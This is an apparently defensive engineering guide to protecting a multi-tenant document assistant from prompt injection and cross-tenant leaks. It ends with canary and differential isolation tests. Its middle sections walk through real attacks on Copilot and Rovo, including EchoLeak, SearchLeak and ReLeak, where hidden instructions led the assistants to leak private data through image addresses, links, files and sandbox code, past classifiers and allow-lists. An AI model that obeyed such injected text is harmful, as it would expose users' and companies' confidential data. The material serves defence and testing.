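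### Fixing the whole plan first

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) goes further and calls the planning model only once per request, to write a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through every step, including both branches of any "if", and rejects the plan if a step would break a policy. The planning model can't revise a rejected plan, because repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes the check.

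SPA with GPT-5.4 nano completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about 53% of the plans, mostly for passing untrusted text to a tool that required trusted input.

Most of the security in this test came from fixing the plan. Only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without the label checks, and none succeeded with them. The checks still matter because an assistant following a fixed plan can pay the right invoice to the wrong account if an attacker supplies the account number. An operator could reduce the overhead of the checks by requiring trusted values only for inputs that determine where money or data goes.

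AgentDojo probably makes this approach look more practical than it is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. It introduced 60 tasks that all do, such as purchases where a web page gives a necessary instruction like "Please log in first". CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. The example assistant would have the same difficulty with a complaints procedure, which it has to read to learn the next step.

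### Asking a person

When a policy blocks an action, the assistant can ask the employee to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated how much label checks limit an agent, because those studies compared a protected agent that worked without approvals with an unprotected one that would need constant human supervision to be safe. They instead count the approvals each design needs and the tasks it completes without any.

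| Agent, using o3-mini | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Approval only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The approvals are totals for the AgentDojo tasks each agent completed, averaged over five runs. Prudentia, the researchers' own system, adds planning to FIDES. Prudentia tells the model which label its prompt has and which policy each tool follows, and requires the model to justify opening any hidden text. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

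Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs and each needs a consequential action, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement also covers anything the user overlooked, so the planning model will treat any hidden text in the email as trusted. The assistant should therefore show the extracted text when it asks for an endorsement.

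The study assumes that people reject every malicious action, so it doesn't measure how often they would approve one by mistake. The researchers warn that users who see frequent requests may start approving them without reading. This is a good reason to ask for fewer approvals, even if each one takes only a few seconds.

The example assistant can reasonably run searches and ticket lookups without approval, because they use the employee's own rights and change nothing. It can also send email within Alder automatically if every recipient is allowed to read all the sources and the message contains no links. Email to an outsider should require approval once the prompt contains untrusted text. The approval screen should show the address, the full message and the documents it draws on.

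### Answers that several people will see

Even a careful reader can approve a message that leaks data. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an assistant that drafts email replies. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the email to propose the day of the month that matches Project X's revenue in millions. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant finds the $7 million figure in her files and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the message, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

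Bhatt and colleagues say that CaMeL wouldn't stop this, because the attack can leak the data in disguised form without changing the sequence of actions. A strict label check would still stop it, since the draft, whatever its wording, inherits the revenue report's reader set, and Bob isn't in that set. But if the system then asks Alice for approval without naming the report, she will probably approve the date.

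Their remedy, participant-aware access control, is to retrieve only documents that everyone involved may read. If P is the set of participants and A(u) is the set of chunks that user u may read, the search uses

A(P) = the intersection of A(u) for every u in P

In a conversation shared by an Alder employee and a Birch employee, this leaves the 10,000 scraped chunks. A builder could easily make the mistake of adding both people to the search filter's list of readers. The filter accepts a chunk if any entry matches, so the search would cover every chunk that either person may read, 12,000 in all, and show each company the other's documents. The filter has to check each participant separately and require all the checks to pass.

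Participants can change during a conversation. If a Birch employee joins later, the server has to hide earlier answers that used Alder's documents and leave those answers out of the next prompt.

The rule also blocks some legitimate uses. When an Alder employee drafts a message to a supplier about their contract, the search excludes the contract, which the supplier has already signed, unless the supplier is in its reader set. Bhatt and colleagues let the user consent explicitly in such cases. The assistant should ask before it retrieves the contract, while the employee can still see which document they are agreeing to share.

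### Notes that return to the knowledge base

The note tool can carry an attack from one conversation to another. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the money goes to the attacker. The invoice doesn't need to contain an instruction, because the user gives the instruction to pay.

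A note must keep the combined label of everything that was in the prompt when the assistant wrote the note. The server must set this label, because if the model could choose who can read the note, a hidden instruction could make it public and show Alder's contract terms to all 50 tenants.

Notes without a label should count as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a hostile page could be treated as trusted if its label is forgotten.

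SPA stores results with their labels and shows the planning model only a description of each one, such as "supplier's quotation, with price and delivery date". The planning model writes this description before any tool runs, so the untrusted text can't influence it. If a later plan uses the stored result, the result keeps its original label. In a version of AgentDojo with several requests per conversation, SPA with label checks reused the right result in 89.9% of cases where one was available.

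Without label checks, letting the planning model directly read the stored results raised the share of completed tasks from 62.5% to 65.9% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. Girrens and Wang note that the attack they used is a weak test of instructions that take effect later, so the added risk may be greater than measured.

An employee can check the pump-seal note against the manufacturer's data sheet and approve it. As with a promoted upload, the approval should cover only one content hash. If the assistant later adds to the note or summarises it with other sources, the new version needs its own label.

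## Closing the routes by which data leaves

Suppose the operator now requires approval for every email to an outsider. The pump page can still get a price out of Alder's supplier contract, because displaying an answer isn't a tool call and the policies on tool calls don't cover it. An image is enough:

1. Following the page's hidden instruction, the model adds an image to its answer. The image's address is on the page owner's server and ends with the contract price.
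2. The orchestrator sends the answer to the employee's browser.
3. The browser requests the image from that address, as it does for any image on a web page.
4. The page owner's server logs the address, and the page owner reads the price in the log.

The employee doesn't click anything and may notice only a broken image. A web address can be several thousand characters long, so the address of one image can carry an entire 300-token chunk.

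Images are only one of the routes.

| Route | Where the data is | What sends it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | In the image's address | The browser displays the answer |
| Link | In the link's address | The user clicks |
| Preview | In the link's address | A chat or mail program fetches the page to show a preview |
| Saved or shared file | In a link inside the file, or in its text | A program processes the file, or the attacker reads it |
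| Web search or page retrieval | In the search terms or the address | The assistant calls the tool |
| Code sandbox | In any network request | The assistant runs code |
| Trusted server | In an address passed to a permitted service | The service fetches that address |

Data can leave through a shared record without being sent to an outside address, so a firewall would not block it. Willison describes a demonstration on Atlassian's products that worked like the Supabase attack, with internal data ending up in a support ticket that the attacker could read.

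### Seven attacks on deployed products

Researchers have used most of these routes to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Atlassian's Rovo, two assistants that search a company's messages and files. In all seven attacks below, the assistant used the victim's access rights.

| Attack | Where the hostile text was | What failed to stop it | What sent the data out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
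| EchoLeak | An outsider's email | Injection classifier, link filter, image allow-list | A Microsoft Teams service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | A link the victim clicked | Output filter, image allow-list | Bing | By June 2026 |
| Rovo, uploaded file | A file the victim uploaded | The setting that disables web search | Rovo's page-retrieval tool | Not when disclosed |
| RovoBlast | A link the victim clicked | Very few safeguards existed | Rovo's research agent | By August 2026 |
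| ReLeak, image | An outsider's email | Injection classifier, probably the image allow-list | Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved file | An outsider's email | Injection classifier | Microsoft's file processing | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | An outsider's email | Injection classifier, network block | The code sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Ravia's team at Aim Labs got past each of Copilot's safeguards. The team wrote an email whose instructions seemed meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. The email was long and covered many workplace topics, so that one of its chunks would match almost any question an employee asked. Copilot then put private data into an image address. Its filter removed outside links but missed one of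 the ways to write them in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.

The last barrier was the page's content security policy, which limits where the browser may load images from. The policy had 29 entries, 11 of which covered every subdomain of a site. One entry included a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

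*SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot that used a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link's address included a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the victim had typed it. In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and put its title, which can include a login code, into an image address. Copilot had a safeguard that turned dangerous formatting into plain text, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The request went to Bing, which was on the allow-list, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address.

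PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a victim who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo append ticket and document contents to a URL and open it. The attack worked even when the organisation had turned off web search, because that setting did not disable Rovo's tool for opening pages. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and published it more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. Rovo also displayed images from URLs the model wrote, which gave attackers another way to extract data.

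Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a separate flaw in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, which Atlassian has fixed. As with SearchLeak, a link carried the attacker's prompt into the victim's session. Rovo showed no warning, and its research agent, which could browse any website, sent the data out. Customers can't fully remove Rovo, according to *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026), but they can disconnect data sources and disable browsing agents, as Varonis recommends.

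**ReLeak.** On 3 December 2026, the EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each started with an email that the victim didn't have to open. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

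The image attack used Bing again, this time without a click. Varonis had reported SearchLeak as patched in June, so the earlier fix probably closed one path to Bing's fetching service and left another open. In the file attack, Copilot saved a document containing a link with private data in its address, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the data arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the document. In the code attack, Copilot ran a program that contacted the attacker's server directly, although Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that the sandbox had no network traffic.

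Microsoft received the three reports between 29 July and 20 August. The code fix therefore took between 28 and 50 days, and the image fix between 87 and 109. An operator that depends on a vendor's assistant may have to wait that long for a repair, so it needs a way to turn off a single feature in the meantime.

### Why a tenant filter would not have helped

All seven attacks took data that the victim was entitled to read, so a tenant filter would have let it through. Alder's office firewall would probably not have helped either, because in each attack the request that reached the attacker seems to have come from the vendor's servers. Alder's network would have carried only ordinary traffic to Microsoft or Atlassian. This also makes it harder to remove outside communication, the last of Willison's three conditions. Varonis points out that the assistant in SearchLeak had no internet access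 of its own.

Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside text from internal documents in the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak. Labels alone can't ensure that separation, and keeping the two in separate prompts would stop the assistant from comparing a supplier's email with Alder's contract.

The reports are good evidence of design weaknesses, since one working attack proves that a safeguard can fail. They don't show how common real attacks are, because researchers set out to find these flaws, and they don't show how often each attack worked. Researchers also concentrate on popular products, so the list doesn't show that Copilot and Rovo are worse than their competitors. Cato, Varonis and PromptArmor all sell security products and have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

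Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers, and Cato knew of no real attacks using ReLeak. But a victim might not notice such an attack. In PromptArmor's test, a user who reopened the chat saw the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

### Displaying the answer

The safest default is to display answers as inert text. The interface creates only a few kinds of formatting, such as paragraphs, lists and bold type, and shows everything else the model writes as literal characters. A renderer that can't create images doesn't have to recognise every way of writing one, as Copilot's filter had to do for links.

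The renderer has to process each piece of text before the browser receives it. Waiting for the complete answer would also have stopped SearchLeak, but users would see an empty screen until the model finished. The main drawback of inert text is the loss of diagrams and charts, which matters when an employee asks how to fit a pump seal.

Links need a different rule, because employees should be able to check sources. The model can cite a chunk by its number, from 1 to 5, and the server builds the link from the source address in that chunk's provenance label. The scraper recorded this address before the employee asked the question, so it can't contain the contract price. A small leak remains, because the model chooses which sources to cite. If the page owner's site supplied all five chunks, the link the employee clicks could reveal up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Under this rule, employees lose links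 to useful pages that the search didn't return.

Data can still leak if a builder instead allows any address that appears word for word in a retrieved chunk. The page owner could list 26 image addresses, one for each letter, and have the model display them in the order that spells a name. If images load automatically, ten requests reveal a ten-letter surname, even though the model only copied addresses from the page.

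The browser should also block outside content from loading automatically. The operator can set a content security policy that allows images only from its own server. To keep diagrams from manuals, the indexer can copy them at ingestion, and the server can insert the stored copy when the model cites the diagram's number. These copies take up storage and may be out of date. The policy is a useful backup if the renderer has a fault, but it doesn't normally stop a user from clicking a link, and it has no effect when another program displays the answer.

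### Files, messages and previews

Emails, notes and exported documents need the same treatment, because the operator often doesn't control the program that opens them. A mail program may turn a plain-text web address into a link, and a chat program may fetch the address to show a preview. The server should remove any address that didn't come from a source record before it sends a message or saves a file. An employee who asks for a report with live links to a supplier's website will have to add them by hand.

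ReLeak's file attack shows that the operator also has to consider programs that open files automatically. In the example, these might include a virus scanner, a preview generator and the indexer that turns notes into chunks. None of them needs to follow links inside a file, so the operator can block their outside connections, although a scanner that normally checks suspicious links online will then miss some dangerous ones.

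To test the block, the operator can save a file containing a link to a server they control and watch that server's log. The test has to continue after the conversation ends, because every request in Cato's tests came after the chat closed. An hour is a reasonable minimum, and overnight is better if any service processes files in batches.

Removing addresses doesn't protect a record that the attacker can read directly, such as the attacker's own support ticket. The server has to check that everyone who can open the record is allowed to read the data, as it would for the recipients of an email.

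### Web tools and prompts in links

The example assistant can't search the web or open pages, but customers will probably ask for both. The search company receives whatever terms the assistant sends, and the owner of a page receives the address used to open it. To keep private data out of searches, the server can write the search terms from the employee's question alone, before any private chunk enters the prompt. But then the assistant can't look up a part number it found in Alder's contract unless the employee types it.

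A tool for opening pages should accept an address from the employee or a source record, but never one the model has written. Employees can still open pages they know about, but the assistant can't explore a website by guessing addresses or filling in its search form. The tool should also refuse a series of addresses from the same retrieved page, because the order in which it opens them could spell out a name.

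An operator that turns off a web feature should check which tools the orchestrator still gives the model. In Rovo, turning off the web search setting removed the ability to search but left the more dangerous ability to open a URL.

In SearchLeak and RovoBlast, the text that seemed to come from the user came from a link. According to The Next Web, an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot used the same technique, and Microsoft patched that version in January 2026, months before Varonis published SearchLeak. The simplest fix is to ignore prompts in links. If customers want to share prompts this way, the interface can put the text in the input box and wait for the employee to press "send", which adds one click. An employee may still send the prompt without reading it, so the server should treat the text as untrusted.

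### Code sandboxes

Many assistants can write and run code, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. ReLeak broke out of one in 2026, and so did the attack in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), in which a malicious document gave the attacker a live channel into the victim's Copilot session. The attacker could send a prompt, read the reply and decide what to ask next. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports a similar result from a malicious add-on.

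A channel like this lets the outsider in the example see the assistant's replies, which they could not do before. With this two-way connection, the outsider can try different wordings, as the Birch user can, but with Alder's rights.

The network block has to be outside the sandbox, for example in the host machine's firewall, because hostile code may be able to change settings inside. It should cover every kind of connection, including domain name lookups, which are easy to forget. A lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so the name itself can carry data. Internal services can also provide a route out, as when OpenAI agents reached the internet through a package service.

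The operator should then test the block by running code in the sandbox that tries to:

- open a web page by name and by numerical address
- look up a new name under a domain the operator owns
- reach the ticket database and other internal machines
- download a software package

Every attempt should fail, and no request should appear in the log of the operator's test server. The operator should repeat the test after each update to the sandbox or the network. Passing shows only that the tested paths are closed, but it is much better evidence than a claim in a vendor's documentation.

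Without network access, the assistant can't download current exchange rates or install an unusual software package. The operator can install common packages in advance, and employees can upload the data they need. If a task requires a connection, the operator should run it in a separate sandbox that never receives private data.

### Reviewing the allow-list

An allow-list limits where the first request goes, but it doesn't control what the permitted server does next. Data got out through Teams and Bing in this way. Varonis recommends treating any allowed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible way for data to leave.

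For each domain, the operator needs to find out whether:

- any service there fetches an address that it receives, as previewers, translators and image searches do
- any page there redirects visitors to an address of their choice
- strangers can create their own sites there or read its access logs

Copilot's list of allowed sites included every SharePoint site, even those belonging to an attacker. Ravia's team first got data out through its own SharePoint site, although that version of the attack required the victim to accept an invitation.

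When an image request is redirected, the browser checks the new address against the content security policy before it loads the image. A tool running on the operator's server checks redirects only if a programmer wrote that check, so it should test every address in a chain of redirects, as the scraper does.

Reviewing large domains is slow, and a review can become outdated when a domain's owner adds a feature. An allowlist entry such as "every subdomain of Bing" covers more services than an operator can examine. The example assistant can avoid most of this work by listing only its own image server, provided that server returns stored files and never fetches an address on request. Employees will then sometimes see a link instead of a picture.

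## Testing for leaks between tenants

An operator can't rely on complaints to find leaks between tenants. A Birch employee who gets an answer based on Alder's contract probably won't recognise the source, and an attacker who does has no reason to report it. The operator has to plant documents that belong to one tenant and try to retrieve them as every other tenant.

Testing each tenant alone isn't enough to find leaks between tenants. The MongoDB ticket *Investigate test tenant data isolation in jscore passthrough suite with multiple tenants* describes a test suite that ran with a single tenant, so it could only confirm that tenants can read and write their own data.

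### Canary documents

A canary document is a document planted with a unique string, so that finding the string elsewhere proves a leak. *ContextLeak* (2025), a method for detecting leaks of private examples from prompts, uses strings of 64 random hexadecimal digits. Sixteen digits are enough here, since they allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and a shorter string is more likely to appear whole in a log that cuts off long lines.

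The string needs realistic text around it, because vector search matches meaning and no ordinary question resembles random digits. To check whether a provider trains on customers' files, *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) plants plausible documents and asks questions written to match them. Alder's canary could be a short contract with an invented supplier, Tarnbrook Valves, and a notice period of 137 days. The unusual number can reveal a leak even if the model paraphrases the contract and drops the string.

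The invented name is included to test systems with a knowledge graph. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that these systems leak less of the source text but more of the names and relationships taken from it. In one test on healthcare data, an attack extracted 72.8% of the relationships. The name, number and string should be in the same paragraph so that the indexer is unlikely to separate them.

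Each of the 50 tenants gets a canary about notice periods, with its own name, number and string. All 50 then match a question on that subject roughly equally well, so a search without a filter will return other tenants' canaries.

Before looking for leaks, the tester signs in as Alder and confirms that the question finds Alder's canary. Without this check, an empty index would pass every test. The tester also needs to keep a list of canaries and their owners outside the knowledge base. If the test used the chunk's label to identify its owner, an Alder chunk wrongly labelled "Birch" would count as Birch's, and the test would miss the leak.

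In a test copy of the system, everyone in a tenant can have access to its canary. In production, however, an Alder employee might find the 137-day notice period and believe it. The operator can restrict each production canary to a test account, but this tests only the "user:" entry in the filter. To test the "tenant:" entry, the operator can add two tenants with no real customers.

### Checking the prompt as well as the answer

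A model may receive another tenant's chunk and not mention it, so a test that checks only the answers can miss the leak. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tested an assistant's memory on 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. Without access control, 82% of prompts contained something that a person in the conversation wasn't allowed to see, but only 7 of 9,984 answers gave a fact about the wrong person. The review of the answers counted only that kind of error, so it may have missed other disclosures.

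The result also depends on the stage at which the tester checks for leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a finding that filtering after the search exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. In Liu's experiment, the same design put no forbidden item in any prompt. The results probably differ because the first figure includes queries where the search fetched unauthorized text and the filter then removed it.

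The test should record the chunk identifiers in each search's shortlist, the list sent to the reranker and the final prompt, along with all tool results and the answer. A forbidden chunk in the prompt is always a failure. One that appears only in the shortlist is less serious, but in the example it still means the tenant filter did not run during the search.

### The test matrix

A test matrix lists who is asking, whose data they want, which route they use, and whether the system should allow the request. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends keeping the matrix in a human-readable file that the test program uses directly. When a permission changes, a developer can then update the file without rewriting the tests.

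| Route | What the Birch tester does | Where to look for Alder's data |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search | Asks about notice periods | Shortlist and prompt |
| Keyword search | Searches for Alder's canary string | Shortlist and prompt |
| Reranker | Asks about notice periods | List sent to the reranker |
| Graph expansion, if used | Asks about a supplier that both companies use | Names and relations, as well as chunks |
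| Fetch or preview by identifier | Requests Alder's chunk by its number | Response and error message |
| Ticket tool | Asks for a canary ticket by its number | Tool result |
| Caches | Repeats a question Alder has just asked | Answer and its source |
| Logs and traces | Opens every log that Birch can see | Full text of each entry |
| Exports | Downloads a report or conversation | File, including its hidden parts |
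| Conversation history | Opens an Alder conversation by its number | Response and the next prompt |

In the keyword test, the assistant may repeat the string the tester typed, so finding it in the answer doesn't show a leak. The tester has to look for the 137 days or the supplier's name instead.

Different routes to the same data can enforce different rules. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a production memory service. They divided one tenant's 24 agents into four groups. One agent in each group saved two secrets, one for the group and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, making 192 attempts. The search returned a secret in 72 of the 164 attempts where it shouldn't have, and failed to return one in 4 of the 28 attempts where it should have.

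Fetching by identifier had a different fault. The code checked only the tenant, so an agent could read another group's data even though the server had the agent's identity. The operator fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, all 36 forbidden requests failed and all 36 permitted ones succeeded. These leaks were within a tenant, comparable to a leak between Alder's departments, and the separation between tenants held.

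Logs and previews need tests too, because testing only the search would miss leaks through them. SC Media's *4 vulnerabilities in Dify expose cross-tenant data* (2026) reports flaws in Dify, a widely used platform for building AI applications. One flaw, in the tracing system, let attackers set up a lasting copy of an application's messages and responses. Another let any user of the management console preview any document.

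Fifty tenants make 2,450 ordered pairs (50 × 49). With two user roles and ten routes, the full matrix has 49,000 cells. All the canaries match the same question, so one search that returns 50 chunks can reveal all 49 forbidden canaries, and 50 searches cover every pair for one role. Fetching by identifier takes one request per pair, but at MemClaw's median of 296 milliseconds, 2,450 requests take about 12 minutes. Most search tests can stop once the orchestrator has built the prompt, without waiting for the model.

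A request can be allowed, be denied or fail for another reason. If the test counts every error as a denial, a server that rejects requests because they arrive too fast will look secure. Margalit and colleagues' test program retries those requests.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) warns that telling users about records they aren't allowed to see reveals that the records exist. OWASP's sample tests check for HTTP status code 403 ("forbidden"), which is reasonable when a role lacks permission for an action. For another tenant's document, 404 ("not found") is safer, and the repaired MemClaw returns it. The tester should send one request with a real Alder identifier and one with an invented identifier, and confirm that the replies match.

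### Revoked, deleted, unlabelled and forged

*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) describes a detector for servers that return any object a user requests without checking permission. Its test scenarios include references to other tenants' objects, guessed identifiers and requests made after access has ended. Tests of the assistant need similar cases, plus some specific to a document store.

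To test revoked access, the tester opens a conversation as an Alder employee, retrieves the canary and then closes the account. The old login token, the open conversation and any cached answer should all stop working. The test should record how long each takes to stop, because a nightly synchronisation may leave access open all evening, and a test the next morning would miss it.

To test deletion, the tester deletes a canary document and then searches for it as its owner, who would otherwise be allowed to see it. The search should cover notes, summaries and caches made from the document. The tester should also cut the network connection during a deletion, because if the program sends its delete request only once, the document may remain in the store even though the user's screen shows it as deleted.

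To test for missing labels, the tester tries to save a chunk with a blank reader set, which the database should reject. The tester then puts such a chunk directly into a test copy of the index and checks that no tenant can retrieve it.

Forged identifiers can arrive by several routes, so the tester changes "birch" to "alder" in a token without signing it again, adds a tenant name to a tool's inputs, and puts one in the request's headers. MemClaw's gateway removes any agent name that the client supplies and inserts the one tied to the credential. A correctly signed token should produce an error if it has no tenant or has expired.

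### Comparing results with and without Alder's documents

The canary test finds Alder's text only in places where the tester looks. A stronger test checks whether Alder's documents have any effect on what a Birch user sees. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the formal version, called noninterference: a user's view must stay the same when everyone else's inputs are removed. For a Birch user u, a question q and a store D, this requires

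view(u, q, D) = view(u, q, D without Alder's private documents)

The differential test works as follows:

1. The operator makes two copies of the system, one with all 60,000 chunks and one without Alder's 1,000.
2. A Birch test user asks both copies the same few hundred questions, in alternating order.
3. The test program compares the chunks returned, their order, their scores and the response times.
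4. The operator repeats the comparison with two copies that both contain all 60,000 chunks, to measure the ordinary variation.

The fourth step is necessary because many approximate indexes are built using random choices, so two indexes of the same data can return slightly different results. The model's answers vary even more, so prompts are easier to compare than answers. The questions should cover subjects on which both companies have similar documents, because Alder's files would otherwise rarely compete with Birch's.

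This test can detect a fault that returns no forbidden text, such as post-filtering that leaves Birch with too few chunks. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes that its proof of noninterference fails if excluded text changes which permitted records the search selects. Liu measured a related effect by adding facts about other people to the memory. An unfiltered search found 97.4% of the relevant permitted items with none of these facts added, but only 61.6% with eight. When the system checked permissions before ranking, the share stayed at 97.4%, and the search returned the same 20 candidates every time.

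Some differences are hard to remove. Liu's guarantee doesn't cover word weights in a shared keyword index. But the example keeps its private keyword indexes separate, so any change in their scores is a fault. The operator has already accepted that other tenants affect vector search times and the load on the model server, and needs to investigate only if these effects grow. Alder's chunks also change the links in the shared vector index, which can occasionally alter Birch's results.

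To test for timing leaks, the operator can use the same method as an attacker. Espiritu and Cash describe a test that first times two queries, one known to match nothing and one known to match one row. It runs each query several times and keeps the shortest time, because other traffic usually slows responses. A new query that takes longer than the midpoint between those two times probably matched a hidden row.

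The operator might log in as a Birch user and guess from response times which of 400 ticket numbers exist, when half belong to Alder and half to nobody. If response times don't depend on whether a ticket exists, about half the guesses will be right, and accuracy will fall between 45% and 55% in roughly 95% of such tests. Accuracy of 70% would show a leak, but 52% wouldn't rule out a weak one that an attacker could exploit by taking more measurements.

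### What zero leaks can prove

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cross-tenant leakage rate, the share of test queries that leak, for each ordered pair of tenants and averages the results. The average can hide a serious fault. If Birch could read all of Alder's data and the other 2,449 pairs were secure, the average would be 0.04%. The operator should also report the rate for the worst pair.

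A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If each query leaks independently with probability p, the chance of no leaks in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Arceo and Narsing's filtered tests found no leaks in 300 probes, which puts the upper bound on the leak rate near 1.0%. With no leaks in 90 probes, the bound is near 3.3%. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes with no leaks. Margalit and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious. For no leaks in 80 probes, it gives a bound of 4.6%, compared with 3.7% from the formula above.

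These bounds assume independent probes, and probes written from one template are not independent. "Show me Alder's supplier contract" and "Show me Cedar's supplier contract" run the same code and will usually succeed or fail together. If n probes come in groups of m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 to 1, the effective number of probes is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 300 probes from ten templates, m (the number of probes per template) is 30. If ρ (the correlation between results from the same template) is 0.5, the 300 probes give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 1.0% to about 14%. If probes from the same template always give the same result, the effective number is ten and the bound is 26%. You can't estimate ρ from a test that finds no leaks, because every result is the same.

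Testing more samples is also a poor way to verify a filter that behaves the same way every time. If the code for exporting a conversation omits the filter, no number of ordinary searches will reveal the omission. The builder should find every place in the code that reads the store, confirm that each one uses the same function to build the filter, and test each with a permitted and a forbidden request. Unusual values, such as a blank tenant or a company named "public", need their own tests. Arceo and Narsing checked their access rules this way with 48 cases, and all gave the right result.

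Sampling is still useful where behaviour varies, such as in the model's choice of tools or when two requests arrive at almost the same moment. The operator can check labels without sampling by comparing all 50,000 private chunks with the upload records.

### Leaking logs in the Burn-After-Use experiments

Zhang and colleagues' system gives each department its own model and document store and deletes conversation data after use. Two of 20 log entries visible to a tenant contained leaked data. In a separate test, 2 of 35 attempts to obtain the password of a tenant's vector database succeeded.

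The log result is a useful warning because separate models and stores didn't prevent the leak. But the samples are very small. The 95% Wilson interval is about 3% to 30% for 2 in 20, and about 2% to 19% for 2 in 35. The paper combines the tests into a "92% defense success rate", which is hard to interpret because a leaked log entry and a guessed password are different kinds of event. It also reports that no prompt obtained another department's data, but doesn't give the number of prompts. The tested design has little in common with the example's shared model and store, so these rates can't predict how often the example would leak.

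In the deletion tests, data remained in 3 of 30 trials after a program crash and in 4 of 30 when the network, the server or a locked file interfered. The overall success rate of 76.75% includes a 50% figure for screen capture that the researchers assumed rather than measured.

To test its own logs, the operator can ask a question as Alder that retrieves the canary. It then searches for the string, the number and the supplier's name in every log, trace and error report that Birch's users can open. It should also search the logs that its support staff can open, since they may have no reason to see customers' contracts. A text search won't find the canary in vectors or compressed data, so the operator also has to check which fields each log records.

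### Breaking the filter on purpose

A test suite that always passes may be unable to detect leaks, so the operator should switch the tenant filter off in a copy of the system and confirm that the tests report them. A forbidden request that still returns nothing there provides no evidence about the filter. Only 56 of Arceo and Narsing's 90 injection probes caused leaks when the agent's loop ran on the server without the filter. The other 34 couldn't have revealed that the filter was missing, so the upper bound on the filtered server's leak rate is about 5.2%, rather than the 3.3% calculated from all 90.

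Real mistakes usually affect one path, so switching off the whole filter is a crude test. In mutation testing, a developer introduces one small fault at a time and checks that at least one test fails. Liu's tests caught 71 such faults, including a direct lookup that skipped the permission check. The table adapts this approach to the example.

| Deliberate fault | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
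| Keyword search runs without the filter | Search for Alder's canary string |
| The filter accepts a blank reader set | Search for the unlabelled chunk |
| Fetching by identifier skips the permission check | Request for Alder's chunk by its number |
| The cache key leaves out the tenant | Repeat of Alder's question |
| The filter runs only after ranking | Comparison with and without Alder's documents |

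If no test fails after a developer deliberately adds a fault, either the suite has a gap or the fault had no effect, and the developer has to read the code to find out which. These faults belong only in a copy of the system with synthetic documents, since accidentally deploying one to production could expose real data.

### When to run each test

According to OWASP, most authorization problems appear when developers add or change features without checking the effect on permissions. Engineered Insight's *One Missing Predicate Away from a Breach* recommends also running isolation tests after changes to the model, prompts, access policy or database schema. The slower tests can run less often.

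| When | Tests |
|---|---|
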